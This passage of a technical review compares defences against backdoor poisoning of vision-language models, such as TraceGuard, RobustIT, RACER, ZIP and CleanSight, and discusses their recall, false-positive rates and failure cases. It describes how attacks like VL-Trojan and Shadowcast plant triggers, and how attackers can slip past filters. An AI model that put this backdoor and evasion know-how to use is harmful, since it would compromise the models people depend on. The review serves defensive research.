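The recall figures mean that the CLIP score missed four poisoned samples, VDC missed 16 and TraceGuard missed none. Li and colleagues don't state the remaining ASR for each filter, but since the original rate can't have exceeded 100%, no more than about 4% of attacks still succeeded with any of them. TraceGuard's perfect recall gave it no measurable advantage over the CLIP score, so the four samples the CLIP score missed seem to have had no effect.

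More surprisingly, VDC left 16 poisoned samples and the backdoor almost disappeared, although 23 had been enough for an attack success rate above 80% in the original experiments. The success rate may rise very steeply between 16 and 23 samples, or the samples VDC missed may not have been typical. VDC would be most likely to miss a photograph that contained fruit, and the model would also learn less about the trigger from such a sample.

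The two sets of experiments may also not be directly comparable. Li and colleagues tested a fourth filter, which looks for samples with an unusual density of neighbours. It found only ten of the 116 poisoned samples, leaving 106, yet the ASR fell by 20.94 points. In the original experiments, 58 samples gave an ASR of 97.86%, so 106 should have kept the attack almost fully effective. The reproduced attack seems to have been more fragile, or the results may vary considerably between training runs. Concluding from VDC's result that 16 VL-Trojan samples are harmless would therefore be risky.

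VDC also made many more mistakes here than in Zhu and colleagues' tests, where its false positive rate averaged between 1.55% and 4.12%. A description of a whole scene contains many claims that the multimodal model can misjudge, while a class label contains only one simple claim.

TraceGuard removed almost exactly a tenth of the dataset, which suggests that it kept its provisional selection. The banana phrase could have narrowed that selection to the 116 poisoned samples, but they made up only about 5% of it, perhaps too few for the phrase to qualify. Changing the encoder made no difference to TraceGuard's results on VL-Trojan. Its recall was 100% and its false positive rate 9.55% with all four alternatives, which included an older convolutional CLIP model and a model from outside the CLIP family.

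### Most of the flagged pairs are clean

In the earlier example of a company with 116 poisoned pairs among 23,200, the rates above give these numbers:

| Filter | Poisoned pairs found | Poisoned pairs missed | Clean pairs flagged | Share of flagged pairs that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 112 | 4 | about 1,060 | 9.6% |
| VDC | 100 | 16 | about 3,730 | 2.6% |
| TraceGuard | 116 | 0 | about 2,200 | 5.0% |

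TraceGuard flags 19 clean pairs for every poisoned one. In general, if $\rho$ is the poisoning rate, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false positive rate, the share of flagged pairs that are poisoned is

$$\frac{\rho R}{\rho R + (1-\rho)F}$$

At $\rho = 0.5\%$, even a filter with perfect recall would need a false positive rate of about 0.5% for half of the pairs it flags to be poisoned. All three filters have much higher false positive rates.

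If, as Souly and colleagues' findings suggest, an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned samples however large the dataset is, 116 could be enough in a dataset a hundred times as large. At the same rates, TraceGuard would then flag about 220,000 clean pairs, and only one in 1,900 flagged pairs would be poisoned.

In Li and colleagues' VL-Trojan test, discarding the flagged pairs reduced clean performance only slightly, by at most 1.52 points. The drop was smallest with VDC, even though it discarded the most clean data. However, averages can hide the loss of an unusual type of image, and a company might want to keep flagged pairs that took a lot of work to make.

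At ten seconds each, a person could review TraceGuard's 2,320 flagged pairs in about six and a half hours and the CLIP score's 1,170 in about half that time. One in 20 of TraceGuard's flagged pairs would have the same sentence about a banana, so the reviewer would probably notice the attack within minutes. They could then search the whole dataset for that sentence and restore the clean pairs.

### Attacks with believable responses

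Filters that compare image and text can easily detect VL-Trojan's poisoned samples, because the response, "banana", has nothing to do with the picture. Liang and colleagues chose that word arbitrarily, and the attack doesn't depend on such an obvious mismatch. Other attacks keep the text close to what the image shows.

TrojVLM, for example, only adds words to a correct caption. Shadowcast uses believable pairs that gradually teach the model to confuse one concept with another. BadMLLM is a shadow-activated backdoor, with a topic as its trigger. In CBV, the attacker alters the image but leaves a text that fits it. Li and colleagues tested the filters on all of these, with the following recall and false positive rates:

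| Attack | CLIP score | VDC | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Trojan | 96.55% / 4.58% | 86.21% / 16.17% | 100.00% / 9.55% |
| TrojVLM | 6.64% / 3.52% | 18.36% / 20.06% | 100.00% / 0.00% |
| Shadowcast | 0.00% / 5.18% | 14.00% / 23.41% | 100.00% / 7.39% |
| BadMLLM | 6.48% / 4.43% | 11.56% / 7.76% | 99.45% / 16.17% |
| CBV | 7.60% / 4.91% | 8.00% / 10.59% | 90.00% / 5.79% |

The CLIP score found fewer than 8% of the poisoned samples in seven of the nine attacks on generative models. It removed about 5% of the data each time, so removing samples at random would have worked almost as well. Its success against VL-Trojan is weak evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who writes a more careful response.

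VDC usually found slightly more, but not enough to be useful. Against TrojVLM, it removed a slightly larger share of the clean samples than of the poisoned ones.

TraceGuard's recall averaged 98.4% and was at least 90% on each of the study's 19 attacks, which also included attacks on CLIP itself. Its false positive rate averaged 5.4%. Its result on TrojVLM was perfect, but the reported percentages suggest that about half of that small dataset was poisoned. A phrase shared by the poisoned samples would have been much easier to find there than in a dataset where 116 of 23,200 samples were poisoned.

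A separate experiment supports TraceGuard's approach better. Li and colleagues made weaker versions of five attacks without changing the number of poisoned samples. Shadowcast, for example, succeeded 10.0%, 55.0% or 97.2% of the time, depending on how strongly its samples linked the two concepts. As the attacks became more effective, their samples became easier to distinguish from clean ones using TraceGuard's measurements. With a cut-off that flagged 5% of clean samples, neighbour disagreement alone found 90% of the poisoned samples in the strongest version of Shadowcast, and the CLIP score found 2%.

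No single measurement worked for every attack. Phrase frequency found all the poisoned samples of one attack but only 2% of Shadowcast's. For BadCLIP, an attack on CLIP models, the best measurement found 28%. TraceGuard therefore combines several rankings.

### Where TraceGuard fails

TraceGuard always removes something, even from clean data. It removed 5% to 10% of three clean datasets and 20% of a mixture of four sources. The mixture lost 41% of its samples from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, but only 6% of those from one part of COCO. A company that combines data from several suppliers could lose much of one supplier's clean data. It also couldn't treat the number of removed samples as evidence of an attack, since TraceGuard removed the same share of a clean dataset as of the one poisoned with VL-Trojan.

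A filter can miss every poisoned sample when they make up a small share of the dataset. Li and colleagues varied the poisoning rate of BadCLIP++, another attack on CLIP models. At all four non-zero rates below 5%, TraceGuard removed a tenth of the dataset but none of the poisoned samples. Yet in the main comparison it found every BadCLIP++ sample, although the reported figures imply a poisoning rate of only about 0.3%. Whether TraceGuard works must therefore depend on the rest of the dataset as well as the poisoning rate.

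The choice of encoder can matter just as much. TraceGuard found all the BadCLIP++ samples with its usual encoder but only 1% with ViT-B/16, a closely related encoder. A defender can't know in advance which encoder will reveal an unknown attack.

A higher poisoning rate doesn't always make poisoned samples easier to detect. When the trigger was an ordinary visual concept, TraceGuard's recall fell from 100% at a 10% poisoning rate to 3.38% at 20%. At the 20% rate, the attack still succeeded 90.35% of the time after filtering. Attackers who know how TraceGuard works can also lower its recall, in some cases without weakening their attack.

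An attack can succeed even when the filter has high recall. TraceGuard found 91.33% of the poisoned samples from ToxicTextCLIP, which attacks CLIP models through altered captions, but the ASR was 94.0% after filtering, compared with 93.1% before. Li and colleagues then removed only the poisoned samples that TraceGuard had found, keeping all the clean data, and the ASR was 78.98%. When they removed the missed samples too, it fell to 1.55%.

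The reported percentages fit a total of 900 poisoned samples, which would mean that TraceGuard missed 78. That is less than a tenth of the poisoned samples, but more than three times as many as VL-Trojan needed.

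## What helps when poisoned samples escape the filter?

When a filter misses some poisoned samples, a defender can still make the trigger harder to learn during tuning, repair the tuned model, or disrupt triggers in users' inputs. Most of these defences work on the image. This leaves a large gap, because in *BackdoorVLM*'s tests the text half of VL-Trojan's trigger usually worked almost as well alone as with the image half.

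### Altering images during tuning

A frozen encoder gives a poisoned image the same features on every pass over the data. Liang and colleagues suggest adding noise to the images, or otherwise transforming them, before tuning. The poisoned images' features would then vary, and the model might not learn to connect them with the target response. The preprint doesn't test this. VL-Trojan's trigger moves the features a long way, so mild noise may leave the poisoned images clearly separate from the clean ones.

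Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense*, tested a more elaborate version of the idea. For every training sample, their program makes a second view of the image by masking, scrambling or replacing a random area that covers 1% to 5% of it. The instruction stays the same. The model processes both views, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{cv}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}$$

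The first term is the ordinary tuning loss. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}}$ is the squared distance between the two views' features in a middle layer, so lowering it discourages the model from relying on any small area. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cv}}$ is the cosine similarity between the two views' next-word probabilities, so lowering it makes the outputs less similar. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}$ penalises the model for putting nearly all the probability on one word.

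Fang and colleagues want similar features but different outputs from the two views because, they argue, a normal caption varies a little when part of the image changes, while a backdoored model gives the same fixed response to both. But $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cv}}$ can't distinguish a backdoor from justified confidence, so it also penalises correct answers that ought to stay the same. If the model gives "street" a probability of 95% in both views of a street photograph, the cosine is close to 1, just as it would be for "banana".

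The researchers poisoned 5% of the image-description dataset used for VL-Trojan and tuned three models. These are the attack success rates on COCO:

| Attack | OpenFlamingo, no defence | OpenFlamingo, defended | Otter, defended | BLIP-2, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.9% | 48.7% | 55.0% | 52.1% |
| Blended | 98.5% | 58.6% | 60.4% | 58.1% |
| LowFrequency | 98.9% | 38.7% | 42.8% | 40.1% |
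| WaNet | 96.7% | 45.8% | 48.4% | 46.2% |
| InputAware | 98.1% | 27.1% | 32.8% | 30.6% |
| DualKey | 98.9% | 30.7% | 35.3% | 34.0% |

The defence weakened every attack but stopped none. In a test with BadNets on Flickr30k, the attack success rate was 53.0% with the defence, 71.3% with Fine-Pruning (an older repair method) and 88.5% with STRIP (which looks for suspicious inputs).

Requiring similar features seems to help most. In an ablation with BadNets, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}}$ alone reduced the attack success rate from 98.1% to 65.6%. Adding $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cv}}$ reduced it to 53.7%, and adding the entropy term reduced it to 48.7%. Fang and colleagues still call $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cv}}$ the core of the method. They added the terms in only one order, so the ablation doesn't show how much $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cv}}$ or the entropy term would achieve alone.

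OpenFlamingo's CIDEr score on clean photographs fell from 98.9 to 89.4. Processing two views also roughly doubles the computation needed for tuning, but the finished model runs at its normal speed.

The method alters only images, but $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cv}}$ might still act against a text trigger. If a string in the instruction produces the banana response whatever the image shows, the outputs for the two views will be nearly identical, and the loss will be high. The tests don't show whether this works against text triggers. DualKey has a text trigger but also needs its image trigger, so disrupting the image may be enough to stop it, and VL-Trojan wasn't tested.

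### RobustIT alters the text too

Xun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs*, introduced RobustIT, which alters both parts of the input. It changes the colours of images or flips them horizontally, and it drops words from instructions or replaces them with synonyms. An extra loss keeps the features of the original and the altered input close together:

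$$\lVert H(I) - H(A_v(I)) \rVert^2 + \lVert E_t(x) - E_t(A_t(x)) \rVert^2$$

Here $H$ is the connector's output for an image, $E_t$ is the word-embedding layer's output for an instruction, and $A_v$ and $A_t$ are the alterations. RobustIT also switches off the connector channels that are most active on average, keeping the less active half in the preferred setting. Xun and colleagues expect this to suppress channels that respond unusually strongly to a trigger.

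In tests of RobustIT, researchers poisoned 1% of the data and tuned a small version of Otter, a relative of OpenFlamingo, with its vision encoder and most of its language model frozen. On COCO, RobustIT cut VL-Trojan's attack success rate from 99.1% to 0.44%. It cut the rates of the other six attacks, which had ranged from 15.6% to 98.6%, to about 1%. It also improved captions after tuning on clean data, raising the CIDEr score from 48.0 to 55.3. Tuning took 14% longer with RobustIT.

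The attack's ASR without a defence is less stable than these figures show. In the ablation, also on COCO, VL-Trojan's undefended ASR was only 81.92%. Altering the inputs reduced it to 3.28%, switching off channels to 7.96%, and doing both to 0.58%.

It is doubtful whether the second component finds the trigger's channels. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a channel with an activity of 10 on poisoned samples and 0.1 on clean ones has an average of only 0.2. RobustIT would switch off an ordinary channel with an average of 1 first. The program also smooths the activity scores over time, using

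$$g_{\text{new}} = \beta\, g_{\text{old}} + (1-\beta)\, b$$

where $b$ is the score from the current batch. At $\beta = 1$, the scores never move from their starting values. Yet that setting produced the same ASR of 7.96% as the run in the ablation, and 0.9 produced 6.98%. Unless the starting values already reflected the data, a fixed choice of channels worked about as well as one that followed their activity. Removing half the connector's capacity may itself make the backdoor harder to learn.

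Li and colleagues, who developed TraceGuard, found that RobustIT reduced performance on clean inputs much more. They compared the two defences on MP-Nav, a poisoning attack on the tuning of vision-language models. RobustIT lowered the ASR by 94.33 percentage points and clean performance by 36.83 points, while TraceGuard lowered them by 93.67 and 14.17 points. The undefended model had an ASR of 94.33% and a clean accuracy of 88.33%, which implies that RobustIT eliminated the attack but left a clean accuracy of about 51.5%, a loss that makes its low ASR less meaningful.

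Some loss of accuracy may be hard to avoid. When Li and colleagues removed exactly the poisoned samples, plus enough clean ones to match TraceGuard's total, accuracy still fell to 71.17%. RobustIT scored about 20 points lower. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, who may have had less success adapting RobustIT to a new task. The tasks also differ, since Xun and colleagues scored only captions. A model trained to give a photograph and its mirror image the same features could still write a good caption, but might struggle to say which of two objects is on the left.

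RobustIT is one of the few defences here designed for text triggers. Its tests include two attacks with triggers in both image and text, VL-Trojan and TrojVQA, but none with a text trigger alone. Replacing words with synonyms wouldn't alter a trigger that is a meaningless string, and dropping random words would usually leave it in place.

### Reconstructing the trigger

After tuning, a defender can try to work out the trigger from the model itself. This is called trigger inversion. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, searches for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which determines where the pattern covers the image. For each possible label $t$, it minimises

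$$\text{mean}\;\ell\big(f((1-m)\odot I + m\odot\Delta),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The first term is small when the pattern makes the classifier $f$ assign label $t$ to all the images. The second term keeps the pattern small. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the defender suspects a backdoor and can use the pattern to repair the model, for example by pruning the neurons that respond to it.

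A defender can check a ten-label classifier by searching for a trigger once per label, but a generative model has no short list of outputs to check. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $3 \times 10^{22}$ possible five-token responses, and the defender doesn't know which one the attacker chose. They could guess a likely target, such as a refusal, but would miss an unexpected one, such as a sentence about a banana. Text triggers are also harder to search for, because the defender can't adjust letters in small steps as they can pixels. *Not All Tokens Are Equal* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also gives open-ended outputs as one reason such methods transfer poorly to these models.

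Li and colleagues mention InverTune (2026) alongside repair methods for CLIP models. InverTune combines trigger inversion with selective fine-tuning. CLIP models produce feature vectors rather than sentences, so success on them wouldn't show that a defender can reconstruct a captioning model's trigger.

### Repairing a model without finding the trigger

RACER, a method from Wei and colleagues, does not search for a target. It needs the model's weights and 100 clean samples of images and text, but no information about the attack.

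It relies on how a token's vector changes as it passes through the language model. If $h_t^{(l)}$ is the vector of token $t$ in layer $l$, the inconsistency between two neighbouring layers is

$$I_t^{(l)} = 1 - \cos\big(h_t^{(l)}, h_t^{(l+1)}\big)$$

In the deeper layers, triggers made vectors change direction more sharply in backdoored models than in clean models given the same inputs. An image trigger in LLaVA-1.5 mainly affected the vectors of image tokens, and a text trigger in Qwen2.5-VL mainly those of text tokens.

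RACER therefore averages the inconsistency separately for image and text tokens. Suppose an input has 576 image tokens and 24 text tokens, and a text trigger raises the inconsistency of the text tokens by 0.10. The text average would rise by 0.10, but a single average over all 600 tokens would rise by only 0.004.

The repair alternates between two steps. First, the program searches for a small change to the input vectors that makes the deep layers as inconsistent as possible. This change stands in for the unknown trigger and can affect both image and text tokens. Then the program adjusts the model's weights to reduce the inconsistency under that change, while also training on unchanged clean samples to preserve normal answers.

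Wei and colleagues also give a geometric argument. A vector's total change of direction can't exceed the sum of its turns between layers, so limiting each turn limits the total. But this bound is loose. RACER uses about 22 pairs of layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B, so turns of 10 degrees each would allow a total of 220 degrees, more than the largest possible angle of 180. The evidence for RACER therefore comes from its experiments.

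These covered three models, six triggers and two targets, with a poisoning rate of 15%. Results for LLaVA-1.5 give the ASR for malicious injection first and targeted refusal second:

| Repair | Image patch | Rare word | Word and patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.2 / 99.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on clean samples | 9.2 / 98.8 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Pruning | 53.2 / 30.0 | 78.4 / 24.4 | 87.6 / 30.4 |
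| Fine-Pruning | 0.0 / 88.4 | 100.0 / 94.8 | 90.4 / 92.8 |
| One average over all tokens | 1.6 / 98.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 98.0 / 100.0 |
| RACER | 0.0 / 0.0 | 10.4 / 0.0 | 7.6 / 0.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning nearly removed one of the image backdoors but had no effect on the backdoor triggered by a rare word. A defender who tested fine-tuning only against that image backdoor would have badly overestimated how well it works. Pruning weakened most of the attacks but also made the model's captions much worse. In the runs with an image patch, the caption score fell from 90.0 to 54.0 and from 86.8 to 58.4.

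Across all 36 combinations, RACER reduced the mean attack success rate from 98.6% to 1.1%. The rate fell to zero in 32 of them, and the worst result was 20.4%, for malicious injection with the Blended trigger on LLaVA-1.5. RACER has the strongest result for text triggers among the defences discussed here, and it was tested on generative models rather than classifiers.

The comparison with a single average supports treating image and text separately. Dilution of the text signal can't fully explain why the single average failed, because it also failed to remove refusals caused by an image patch, even though image tokens dominate the average.

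The repair caused a modest loss of accuracy. On questions about images, LLaVA-1.5's changes ranged from −2.8 to +1.9 points. One Qwen2-VL run lost 6.3 points, from 81.8% to 75.5%. Each score comes from only 300 questions, so changes of two or three points could be due to chance. Wei and colleagues also report little loss when they applied RACER to clean models, which matters because a defender usually won't know whether a model has a backdoor.

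RACER wasn't tested against VL-Trojan. It would also need changes before it could repair OpenFlamingo, which takes in image features through cross-attention layers instead of placing them in the token sequence.

### Purifying images in use

Zero-shot Image Purification (ZIP) requires no access to the suspect model's weights. It first degrades each incoming image, for example by blurring it, to destroy any trigger. A diffusion model, which can generate realistic images, then restores the lost detail. The suspect model receives only the restored image.

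Rong and colleagues compared ZIP with BYE on ScienceQA, using LLaVA with a small black square as the trigger. ZIP lowered the attack success rate only from 97.32% to 66.48%, while accuracy on clean questions fell from 91.72% to 79.97%. It is hard to purify an image of a trigger without also losing important details. A blur strong enough to remove a black square may also remove the labels on a school diagram, and the diffusion model can't reliably restore them.

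The effect also depends on the trigger. *BadToken* (2025), which studies backdoors that replace or add particular words in an answer, includes a test of ZIP on word replacement:

| Trigger | ASR without ZIP | ASR with ZIP |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 80% | 71% |
| Patch | 99% | 66% |
| Watermark | 94% | 39% |
| Logo | 98% | 22% |

ZIP reduced the average from 92.75% to 49.5%. When the backdoor added words instead, the average with ZIP was 51.75%. *BadToken* suggests that the diffusion model may introduce errors that resemble a trigger. ZIP also does not address triggers that are text strings in the instruction.

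### Removing image tokens that draw too much attention

Other defences intervene inside the model as it processes an input. According to Li and colleagues, PurMM (2026) suppresses image tokens with abnormal attention. It uses the same kind of signal as BYE, but on one input at a time, so the defender doesn't have to retune the model.

CleanSight, the method in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, works in a similar way. For each attention head, it divides the attention on the image by the attention on the text. If a head normally puts 40% of its attention on the image and 60% on the text, the ratio is 0.67. If a trigger changes the split to 80% and 20%, the ratio rises to 4. CleanSight treats unusual ratios as a sign of a trigger and removes the image tokens that receive the most attention. In the paper's tests, CleanSight brought the ASR close to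 zero for captions and for questions about images, with little effect on ordinary performance.

These results suggest that removing selected tokens can be much more effective than redrawing the whole image, though ZIP and CleanSight were evaluated on different tests. To remove tokens this way, the defender must be able to read the attention weights and drop tokens while the model runs. A customer who only sends images to a remote service can't do this.

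*Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on LLaDA-V, a model that generates text by gradually filling in masked words. The researchers hid the image tokens that most influenced the output, which strongly suppressed the backdoors but also lowered normal performance. With 45% of the image tokens hidden, the models kept about 89% to 91% of their original score on MMMU, a test of questions about images. Hiding more tokens slightly raised the attack success rate (ASR) for targeted refusal, perhaps because a model given so little of the image is more likely to refuse.

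The researchers also use this technique to clean the training data. They run the backdoored model with the influential tokens hidden and replace the poisoned responses in the dataset with the model's new answers. The defender can then tune on the corrected data without discarding the images.

All of these methods assume the trigger is in the image. If the model has learned to respond mostly to VL-Trojan's string rather than the patch, removing the patch's tokens won't stop the target response. ONION's check for odd words could complement them, because it works on the instruction alone.

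### Clean examples in the prompt

Users can give OpenFlamingo several captioned example images before the one they want described. Liang and colleagues varied the number of clean examples from zero to four to test whether they would weaken a backdoor. The attack success rate of conventional triggers fell with more examples, but VL-Trojan's stayed high.

The researchers suggest that the examples direct the model towards the image's ordinary content. This can outweigh a conventional trigger but not VL-Trojan's, which changes the features much more. The result fits this explanation, but the examples also show what a normal caption looks like, which alone could correct a weakly learned response.

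Liang and colleagues suggest more detailed system prompts and better-chosen examples as a possible defence, but don't test either. Anyone who can write the prompt could use both. Extra examples make each request longer and slower, and they offer little protection against the attack for which a defence is most needed.

### Which defence a user can apply

| Defence | Triggers it addresses | Access it needs | Cost on clean inputs |
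|---|---|---|---|
| Noise before tuning | Image | Training images | Untested |
| Cross-view regularisation | Mainly image | Control of tuning | CIDEr down from 98.9 to 89.4 on OpenFlamingo |
| RobustIT | Image and text | Control of tuning | Better captions in its developers' tests; 36.83 points lost in the MP-Nav test |
| RACER | Image and text | Weights and 100 clean samples | −2.8 to +1.9 points on LLaVA-1.5; 6.3 points lost in one Qwen2-VL run |
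| ZIP | Image | Incoming images | 11.75 points lost on ScienceQA |
| PurMM and CleanSight | Image | Attention weights and control of image tokens | Little loss reported for CleanSight |
| Clean examples in the prompt | Conventional image triggers | The prompt | Longer requests |

A company that tunes a LLaVA or Qwen model itself can use any defence that works on the weights, and RACER has the best evidence of working against text triggers. A customer of a remote service can use only ZIP, clean examples and checks on the instruction, unless the operator offers more.

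These tests also used poisoning rates of 1% for RobustIT, 5% for the cross-view method and 15% for RACER, all much higher than a good filter would leave. If a filter missed 16 of 116 poisoned samples in a dataset of 23,200, the rate would be about 0.07%. A backdoor learned from so few samples might be weaker and easier to remove, but it might also produce a smaller anomaly for RACER to correct. A company that combines a filter with a repair should therefore test the combination on a backdoor it plants itself.
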